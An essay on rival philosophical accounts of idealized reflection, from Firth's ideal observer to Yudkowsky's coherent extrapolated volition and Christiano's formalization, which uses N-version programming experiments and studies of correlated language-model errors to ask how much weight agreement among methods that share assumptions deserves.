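# Shared Assumptions in Rival Accounts of Idealized Reflection

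## Four accounts of idealized reflection

In moral philosophy, an account of idealized reflection explains what is right, or what is good for someone, through the attitudes people would have under better conditions than their actual ones, such as more information, more time to think, or freedom from the pull of self-interest. Everyday changes of mind motivate the idea. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives two examples. A thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it is poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this on learning that he is the defense attorney, not the accused. In each case, the later attitude seems better than the earlier one, apparently because of the new information. Philosophers who idealize imagine taking this ordinary kind of correction much further, and they treat the resulting attitudes as authoritative.

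According to ideal observer theory, moral claims are about how a fully informed, impartial and consistent observer would react. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want, or want for herself, if she were fully informed and rational. Reflective equilibrium is the state someone reaches when her particular judgments and general principles fit each other, after she has adjusted both. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further.

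Suppose someone could work out all four accounts fully, and all four implied the same answer to a disputed question, such as whether people may raise animals for food. How strongly that agreement supported the answer would depend on how independent the accounts are. Different people wrote them, decades apart and for different purposes, but if the accounts rest on the same assumptions, their agreement may be little better evidence than one account alone. Judging their independence requires an exact statement of each account and some history, because the people who wrote the later ones had read the earlier ones.

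An idealization procedure is a rule that takes a person's actual attitudes and gives what those attitudes would become under improved conditions. A specification states what the ideal is, and a philosopher can write one without any way to compute what it yields. Nobody has completed any of these procedures, so the agreement in question is hypothetical, and only the specifications can be compared.

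### The ideal observer

The philosopher Kawall notes that many have read David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, but the best-known explicit defense of the theory is Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Firth wanted to explain what moral sentences mean. On his analysis, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This claim is conditional, so it can be true even if no ideal observers exist, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

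Most of the account's content is in its description of the observer. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, lists Firth's six characteristics in a reference entry. The observer knows all the nonmoral facts, including the circumstances of the act, its consequences, and the states of mind of everyone involved. The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular, since an observer who also knew the moral facts would have to know what is right before anyone could use her to define it. She is also omnipercipient, which means roughly that she can picture every event and experience as vividly as if it were in front of her. This adds something to knowledge, because a person can know the death toll of a famine and feel little about it.

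She is also disinterested, meaning she has no interests that attach to a particular person or thing as such. She may care about children, but not about one child because it is hers. She is dispassionate in the same sense, so she has no jealousies, loves or grudges directed at a particular individual. The fifth trait is consistency, so her reactions to the same act do not vary from one occasion to the next. In every other respect she is a normal human being. The analysis needs this last trait because a mind with perfect information and no human sensibility might not react to anything.

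Firth's analysis gives a verdict only where ideal observers agree, because it concerns what "any" ideal observer would approve or disapprove of. If two observers both met all six conditions and one approved of an act while the other disapproved, it would be false that any ideal observer would approve and also false that any ideal observer would disapprove. The analysis does not resolve such disagreements by voting or averaging. The meaning of a moral sentence also does not change with the speaker, and this is the "absolutism" of Firth's title.

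In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Richard Brandt described a "Qualified Attitude Method" that uses the attitudes of a suitably placed person as the standard of correctness for moral judgments, whatever those judgments mean, whereas some other accounts use the device to translate moral words.

### Full information and a person's own good

Firth's observer has none of the features that would make her a particular person. A full-information account, as Sobel (2009) describes it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, instead starts with an actual agent and idealizes only her information about the world and about what the lives open to her would be like. The preferences of this better-informed version then determine what is good for the actual agent.

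Sobel's examples show why actual desires are an unreliable guide to what benefits a person. People can want things that would not benefit them, as when a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. They can also fail to want things that would benefit them, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no wish to eat it but would love it.

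John Stuart Mill supplied an early version with his test of competent judges. If a person who is fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being, whatever its other properties. Henry Sidgwick gave a more exact formula in *The Methods of Ethics*, where a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. These two requirements match Firth's omniscience and omnipercipience, and they persist in the later literature. Kurt Norlin (1995), in a review of Connie Rosati's paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), describes the condition as full comprehension, "both intellectually and imaginatively". Sidgwick had reservations about his formula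 because he thought common sense also finds a dictate of reason in the notion of one's good, and a pure prediction about desires leaves that dictate out.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt returns to the subject and describes an actual psychological process, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate moments. A man who avoids dogs because one bit him at the age of four may know that most dogs are harmless and still have the aversion, since he acquired it by conditioning and not by argument. Brandt thinks repeated, vivid exposure to the facts can undo such conditioning. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it, and irrational if it would fade.

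Brandt adds two conditions that set his version apart. First, the person has only the information available to her, roughly the accepted science of her day and whatever public evidence and logic support, which is far less than omniscience. Second, the therapy is value-free, so nobody may influence the outcome with praise, threats, rewards or loaded language. Which desires survive is then a causal question about a particular mind, which a psychologist could in principle investigate.

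John Rawls also gives an account of this kind in his discussion of a person's good in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls holds that the best plan of life for someone is the one she would choose after careful reflection, in full awareness of the relevant facts and of what carrying out each plan would be like. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self advises the actual one. The accounts share the idea of what Rosati calls a "birds-eye point of view," a standpoint that a person could occupy and that would take in all the points of view she would have in the different lives she might lead.

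Fully informed people sometimes sacrifice themselves for others, so some of what an informed person wants has nothing to do with her own good. An account must therefore also specify which informed desires count toward her good, and Sobel concedes that defenders have found this hard to do exactly.

### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Reflective equilibrium concerns what someone thinks rather than what she wants. Rawls set out the method in *A Theory of Justice*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

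Reflection starts from a person's considered judgments. To make such a judgment, she must be able to get the matter right, which includes being reasonably well informed. She must also be in a fit state to judge, not frightened or upset, for example, and must want to get it right, with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls lets her drop judgments she is hesitant about, though Joseph Raz has objected that low confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it before reflection begins. The judgments can be of any generality, from "that sentence was unjust" to "no one should be worse off because of their race".

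She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, no rule fixes in advance which one she must revise. She may amend the principle to save the judgment, or give up the judgment to keep an otherwise convincing principle. She reaches equilibrium when no conflicts remain.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor repairs, so she ends up with a tidier version of her existing outlook. Rawls described this form without endorsing it. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers all the principles to which her judgments might plausibly conform and all the philosophical arguments for them. She draws on background theories, for instance about personal identity, psychology or economics, and may use what Rawls calls devices of representation. One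 such device is his own original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. Her initial judgments are only provisional fixed points, and Rawls allows that her sense of justice may change radically. He also doubts that anyone could complete the process.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, required background theories to support a principle on grounds somewhat independent of the judgments it already fits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is convinced that no one should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. She then claims further support from two theories: that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and that no one is responsible for their choices. If she denies responsibility only because of her original conviction, the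 theories add no support, and Daniels's condition stops her from counting the same judgment twice. His condition applies within one person's reflection, but agreement between rival accounts raises the same worry that a shared judgment may be counted more than once.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most recent of the four accounts began as an answer to the engineering question of what goal to give a machine far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from the difference between what a person decides and what she wants. In his example, as retold in the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he picks box A. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by handing him box A. To help, she has to work out what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond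 was, and give him that. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating Fred's volition.

CEV applies this to everyone at once, and its definition is a string of clauses. It is our wish if we:

- knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- thought faster, and so got through reasoning for which we now lack the time;
- "were more the people we wished we were", since people have wishes about their own wishes, as a spiteful man may wish he were free of spite;
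- "had grown up farther together", which makes the extrapolation social, so that people change through one another's company as well as through solitary thought.

The definition also limits the AI to acting only where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes cohere instead of interfering with one another. The last two clauses concern the procedure itself. The extrapolation should proceed as we would wish, and its outcome should be interpreted as we would wish.

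*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later, more compact restatement from Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed. It describes the target as what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. This list omits the earlier clause about growing up together.

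Arbital is also more explicit about disagreement. Nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone. If extrapolated humans agreed on nothing, the designers should suspect that they had defined the extrapolation badly. Coherence also depends on how strong a wish is, not only how many people hold it. A few people with a strong wish can outweigh many with a weak opposing one, so a small group that cared intensely about animals could be enough to protect them.

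Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the same idea to explain what "right" means. For a given person at a given moment, "right" means whatever extrapolating that person's mind at that moment would yield. If someone asks what is right and then takes a pill that makes her want to kill, murder does not become right, because the extrapolation still starts from the mind she had when she asked.

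### Christiano's formalization

None of these definitions is precise enough for a machine or a mathematician to use without further interpretation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to write one that was in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI its values by pointing to a process that would identify them, instead of listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short statement of the target, defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the speaker would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U. That definition is no more exact than the phrase "idealized process", which Christiano set out to replace.

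His construction has two parts. The first is a mathematical model of one human being's brain, which can be the simplest model that fits a record of that brain's inputs and outputs. The second is a complete description of an imaginary environment in which the modelled person can think for a very long time and use enormous computing power. U is defined as the utility function she outputs at the end.

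Nobody has to carry out the imaginary deliberation. Christiano hopes a capable AI could form good estimates of its result, U, without doing so. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (erabinov, 2023) compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is definite, and although nobody will ever count the primes, a mathematician can estimate it quite well because the number of primes below a large N is close to N divided by the natural logarithm of N.

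Christiano thought the result was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He later worried that a real AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract, and that hypothetical people in circumstances so unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

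### One scheme for all of them

Each account has to specify which attitudes to start from, how to change them, which response to read off at the end, and how to combine different people's views.

| Account | Starting attitudes | Changes | Response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer (Firth) | Those of a normal human, nobody in particular | Nonmoral omniscience, omnipercipience, disinterest, dispassion, consistency | A reaction to an act | None; any ideal observer must react alike |
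| Full information (Sidgwick to Railton) | One actual person's desires | Complete and vivid information; for Brandt, repeated exposure to available information | What she would want, or want for her actual self | None, for her own good |
| Reflective equilibrium (Rawls) | One person's considered judgments | Mutual adjustment with principles; in the wide form, also with arguments and theories | The principles and judgments that remain | None; each person reaches her own |
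| CEV (Yudkowsky) | The wishes of all existing humans | More knowledge, faster thought, closeness to their own ideals, growing up together | What they would wish | Only what converges and coheres |
| Indirect normativity (Christiano) | One person's whole brain, as a model | Very long reflection with vast computing power | A utility function | None, unless the modelled person devises one |

Written as a formula, with attitudes a₁ to aₙ for n people, changes T, response R and combination C, the verdict is

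V = C(R(T(a₁)), …, R(T(aₙ))).

A full-information account of one person's good is the case n = 1, where C has no effect. Its defenders have to add something to reach a theory of right action. Brandt asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Sobel lists among the full-information theorists, built a form of utilitarianism on informed preferences. C also has no effect on Firth's account, but for a different reason. T removes so much of what distinguishes people that, if the analysis succeeds, it turns everyone into the same observer.

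CEV does not quite fit the formula. People who grow up together influence one another, so T has to operate on the whole population rather than on each member separately. The closing clauses also make T depend on its own output, because they require extrapolating in the way the extrapolated people would endorse. Reflective equilibrium has a related structure. Its end point is a fixed point, meaning a pair of judgments and principles that further adjustment would leave unchanged. Firth's definition has no such loop because he lists the observer's traits outright.

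### How exact each specification is

A specification is strictly formal if, given its inputs, it picks out a single mathematical object without relying on the reader's judgment. Only Christiano's attempt meets this standard.

Yudkowsky has used chess to explain the need for exactness. Someone writing a chess program can use a computable test of whether a position is won, but not the advice that the program should make good moves, or that a good move is a wise and well-informed one. The test and a search through the possible continuations together define perfect play, which the program can approximate even though no computer could search the whole tree. CEV was supposed to give "beneficial" a similarly exact definition that a program could approximate.

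The 2004 definition falls well short of that, and Yudkowsky introduced it as a statement "in poetic terms". According to Arbital, even expressions like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. The rule for combining people's views is also unsettled. Arbital mentions a model of Bostrom's in which rival views bargain like parties in a parliament. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original proposal, which gives each party some chance of becoming dictator if bargaining breaks down. Suppose 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell were a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. The rest would then have reason to concede almost anything to avoid that risk. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining.

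The philosophers' definitions are moderately precise. Firth's six traits are fairly well defined, except for "normal", which has to cover all of human nature. Brandt's therapy depends on what counts as "ideally vivid" and which moments are appropriate. The definition of reflective equilibrium specifies the end state exactly, as one in which nothing conflicts, but barely specifies how to reach it, although Beisbart, Betz and Brun published a computer model of the process in 2021.

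Christiano's exact definition requires many arbitrary choices. Erabinov asks whether the modelled person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, but their sympathy for others also seems to depend partly on their capacity to suffer. Someone also has to decide whose brain to model and how long the reflection lasts, and any of these choices might alter U. Erabinov objects that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with questions like how long to run a simulation, about which nobody has any intuitions. That seems fair as a point about neutrality, but the proposal is still precise, because each choice of settings defines a single function.

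### Lines of descent

The accounts look less separate because some philosophers belong to more than one family. Brandt used an ideal observer in his early work and cognitive psychotherapy twenty years later. R. M. Hare also belongs to two families. Kawall counts the "archangel" of Hare's moral theory, a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, as an ideal observer, and Sobel cites Hare's *Moral Thinking* among the full-information accounts. Rawls is the most striking case, because *A Theory of Justice* contains both the standard statement of reflective equilibrium and a full-information account of a person's good, which Rawls credited to Sidgwick. Rosati criticizes the full-information accounts as a family, and Sobel's list of that family includes Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Railton.

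One account can also form part of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the ideal observers of Hume and Smith among the devices a person may consider in seeking wide reflective equilibrium. If she finds that such an observer fits her judgments, she gains a new argument for the principles the observer would favor. Her equilibrium and the observer's reaction would then agree partly because she had consulted the observer.

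Arbital names CEV's closest antecedents in academic philosophy as the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Nelson Goodman, the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. Yudkowsky has said that reflective equilibrium and the ideal advisor are attractive for his purpose because both describe a procedure that sounds as if a computer could approximate it. The procedure would start with a model of how a person decides, add true information, run the model for longer, give it more information about itself, and perhaps let it choose some changes to itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm made the connection from machine ethics in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which recommended philosophers' ideal preference theories as a place to look for an AI's goals. Christiano's paper appeared in the same year.

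An author can borrow an idea in order to resist it, so borrowing does not show what the accounts have in common. Rawls discussed the impartial spectator at length, largely to set his own original position against it. Sobel finds it striking that philosophers have converged so broadly on informed-desire accounts of value. He thinks that anyone who sees no good rationale for idealizing should explain how so many excellent philosophers came to believe there was one. His own explanation is that the rationale is a good one, because an informed desire responds to what an option would really be like. Borrowing may be a simpler explanation for some of the convergence, since Rawls and Brandt had read Sidgwick, and nearly everyone after 1971 had read Rawls.

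## Common-mode failure and the weight of agreement

An assumption shared by several accounts can make them all wrong at once. Engineers know this problem from redundant systems, in which several parts do the same job so that the system keeps working when one breaks. Redundancy gives little protection if a single cause can break every part. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

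A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards or methods fail. When methods for answering questions fail this way, they can agree on a wrong answer, and people may take that agreement as confirmation. Agreement is strong evidence when the results are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth is fixed, one result gives no further information about the other. Two thermometers in a room agree because both respond to the temperature. If the room is at 20 degrees and one thermometer reads 23, that error gives no information about the other's reading, unless both hang above the same radiator.

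### Specification, implementation and run

A common cause can affect what the methods are supposed to work out, how people work it out, or a single attempt to do so. In software, these are the specification, the implementation and the run. In moral philosophy, Firth's list of the ideal observer's traits is a specification. An argument that such an observer would condemn eating meat is an attempt to implement it, and one person's effort to imagine the observer's reaction on one occasion is a run.

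*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop 1995) surveys experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and finds that the specification was the major cause of the faults the programs shared. In one experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 known faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed nearly all the other faults but only two of these, so they made up 10 of the 18 that remained. Philosophical criticism may filter errors in a similar way, because rivals can easily spot a mistake that only one author makes but have less reason to question a premise they also accept.

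Even with a sound specification, the people who implement it can make the same mistake, for example by misunderstanding the same piece of geometry. Errors can also coincide because of how a test is run, even through something as trivial as a random number. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none within one model when drawing the answers independently. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed, the number that fixes the model's chance choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt.

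### Shared premises, correlated errors and identical answers

A shared premise is an assumption that two or more specifications need to yield their verdicts. If it is false, the specifications need not err on the same questions. Two navigators may have copies of a chart that misplaces a reef, but the error endangers only a navigator who sails near the reef.

Errors are correlated when methods go wrong on the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. The methods can still give different wrong answers. For example, two navigators might both miscalculate their position near a reef, one placing the ship too far north and the other too far south. Anyone comparing their answers would see that something was wrong. Agreement is misleading only when the wrong answers are identical, because comparing them then reveals no error.

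Correlated errors are more likely to produce identical answers when there are fewer possible answers. Two methods that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must agree, but on an open question, such as what a good life consists of, they could be wrong in many different ways.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, a method for making software reliable, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, each with a small probability p, a majority of three fails with a probability of about 3p². Three programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would together fail about three times in a million. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently.

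Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but were not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

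Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input. They compared these with the results of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and eight on two.

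To see whether chance could explain this, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on a given input, that exactly one fails, and that more than one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

P₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would give roughly 126 joint failures in a million inputs, about a tenth of the number that occurred. The observed count is 100.51 standard deviations above that prediction, far more than the 2.33 Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

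About half of the 45 faults found in the programs involved two or more programs. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot be the whole explanation. The programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as others.

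Programs can share a mistaken assumption and still fail on different inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, two programmers who had to check whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the possible arrangements. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, although the first always failed when the second did.

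Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that apparently different logical errors led to correlated failures. They concluded that certain special cases in the input cause difficulty in various parts of the solution.

A theoretical result by Eckhardt and Lee, which Bishop discusses, explains how correlation can arise even when programmers have no contact and no particular mistake in common. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two versions by separate programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

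E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts, and the variance is the excess. Suppose half of all versions fail on 1% of inputs and no version fails on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Independence predicts that two versions will both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Miller later added that different ways of developing a program may make different inputs hard. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative, in which case versions developed in different ways fail together less often than independence predicts.

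### What the experiment could not detect

Knight and Leveson concede that all 28 programs, including the gold version, might share an unnoticed fault. They call this very unlikely and point out that additional common faults would only strengthen their conclusion. That defense is sound, but an error shared by all 28 would have been counted as a success. This happened in a Norwegian, Finnish and British experiment that Bishop reviews. A later cross-check revealed a common fault in programs that had served as the "perfect" ones, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

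Some earlier experiments had no reference program. The experimenters assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have found an error that both versions shared. Philosophers who compare idealization procedures are in a similar position, because they have no independent list of moral truths against which to check what an ideal observer would approve of or what a completed reflective equilibrium would contain.

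One important difference between the four accounts and the 27 programs is that each account has its own specification. An experiment by John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis, which Knight and Leveson describe, is closer to this case. It used three specifications, each in a different specification language, but one person wrote all three, so in Knight and Leveson's words "independence was syntactic only". The accounts of idealized reflection have different authors, but they borrow from one another, so a difference in vocabulary is weak evidence that two accounts make different assumptions, and settling whether they do requires examining what each account needs.

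### The dispute over the result

Proponents of N-version programming, chiefly Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had tested a careless version of their method. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also said that the acceptance test was too short and the problem too small to allow much diversity, and reported very few identical faults in their own experiments.

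In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, although Kelly's tests may have been deliberately difficult. To get their rival results, the critics had counted faults in the code rather than failures on the same input, so they had not tested independence. A group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included Kelly, did test it, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. The group used a development method close to the one the critics favored, and it also rejected independence.

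The reply also addresses what makes programs diverse. The critics' specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results. Knight and Leveson argue that the resulting programs had practically the same design, so comparing them would reveal few differences. Their own specification was short because they left out everything about how to solve the problem.

Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure is more relevant to the use of agreement as evidence. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure. They replied that a missile system that produces no output has also failed, which is correct for a safety system. But Joseph's narrower definition is better for judging whether agreement supports a claim, because conflicting wrong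 answers would not look like support. Knight and Leveson also define a common-mode failure narrowly, as identical incorrect output given the same input. Their 1,255 cases therefore show that failures were correlated, but not how often a majority would have agreed on something false.

The size of the effect may also be specific to the task. Bishop describes how "error masking" can make failures correlated even when the underlying errors are independent. Suppose a program's output is true if any of several conditions is true. An error that turns one condition from false to true has no effect when another condition is true, so it shows up only on inputs where all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated errors will then tend to fail on the same inputs. If the correct output is false only 1% of the time, joint failures can be about a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts.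 The missile problem contains many such steps, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

He nonetheless accepts the main result. In the NASA experiment, whose task allowed little error masking, a vote among three programs failed on average only about a quarter as often as a single program. Knight and Leveson's single programs had an average failure rate of 700 in a million. Voting reduced that to about 40 in a million, compared with about one in a million if failures had been uncorrelated. Correlated versions were therefore worth having, though they were much less reliable than independent ones would have been.

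### Repeating the question with language models

Recruiting dozens of programmers is expensive, but language models can now produce any number of versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and revise programs. They paired each of 23 models, from several developers, with each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

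Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. The independence model predicted joint failures on 115.36 inputs, but the researchers observed them on 429, an excess of 29.20 standard deviations. Using different programming languages helped little. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this came from one mistake. Two of the conditions concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for another pair of conditions, where the wording allows two ways of measuring an angle. But the mistake about circles looks like an implementation error, since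 "fit inside a circle" has a clear meaning.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and almost any two partners would outvote it. About a third of the groups failed at least once. Those groups averaged roughly 416 failures, and none failed more than 419 times. So voting usually either eliminated failure or left the shared mistake almost unchanged.

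In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) widened the test to 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. None of the models was among the largest of its time. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, the expected number of shared failures under independence is FᵢFⱼ/T. Two programs that fail four and five tests out of ten should therefore share two failures. On average, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and 71.78% did on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

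To measure the correlation, Nogueira and colleagues divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When a single model had written all the programs in a group, the ratios fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Varying the prompt made little difference.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The programs had to determine which values on a grid were connected, and many relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Someone who looked only at the failure patterns would have overestimated how independent the programs were.

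Multiple-choice tests show more directly how often models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from any special similarity between the models.

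Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. They asked 38 models every question five times and, for each pair, counted how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. Agreement remained above chance on average. Differences in meaning between two models' writing hardly predicted this excess agreement, but a measure of differences in the sequential patterns of their text did. The pairs that differed most on that measure showed about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs.

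Whether better models make more independent errors is unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, as do models by the same developer. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two results may not conflict, because the first comes mainly from multiple-choice tests and the second from programs that can fail in many ways.

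### A formula for agreement with a shared flaw

These experiments measure how often methods fail together. We need a likelihood ratio to determine how strongly agreement supports a claim. This ratio is the probability of the agreement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by the ratio gives its odds after seeing the agreement.

Take an invented example in which n methods each either endorse a claim or do not. A method that works normally endorses the claim with probability h = 0.8 if it is true and f = 0.2 if it is false, and apart from the possibility of a shared flaw the methods are conditionally independent. With probability q = 0.2 there is a shared flaw that makes all of them endorse the claim whether or not it is true. Unanimous endorsement can therefore come about through the flaw, with probability q, or without it,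 with probability (1 − q)hⁿ if the claim is true and (1 − q)fⁿ if it is false. The likelihood ratio is

L(n) = [(1 − q)hⁿ + q] / [(1 − q)fⁿ + q].

Without the flaw, q is zero and the ratio is (h/f)ⁿ, which is 4ⁿ here. The table compares the two cases and gives the probability of the claim for someone who began with even odds.

| Methods that agree | Ratio with possible flaw | Probability of claim | Ratio if independent | Probability of claim |
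|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.72 | 256 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |

Four agreeing methods raise the probability to about 0.72, only slightly more than a single method does, and ten raise it less than a single method does. This happens because, once three methods have endorsed a claim, a fourth endorsement is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Three working methods would hardly ever all endorse a false claim, so if the claim is false, the flaw is almost certainly present, and the fourth method will endorse the claim too with probability 0.98. If the claim is true, the first three may well have endorsed it because they were working properly, in which case the fourth still has a one-in-five chance of missing the truth. The fourth method's overall probability of endorsing a true claim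 is therefore only 0.87. As n grows, hⁿ and fⁿ both shrink towards zero, the top and bottom of the formula both approach q, and the ratio approaches 1, so agreement among very many methods is almost no evidence.

In this example, a three-to-one split in favor of the claim supports it much more strongly than unanimity would. The flaw makes every method endorse the claim, so a single dissent proves that there is no flaw. Three endorsements and one dissent then have a likelihood ratio of (0.8³ × 0.2)/(0.2³ × 0.8) = 16, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.94.

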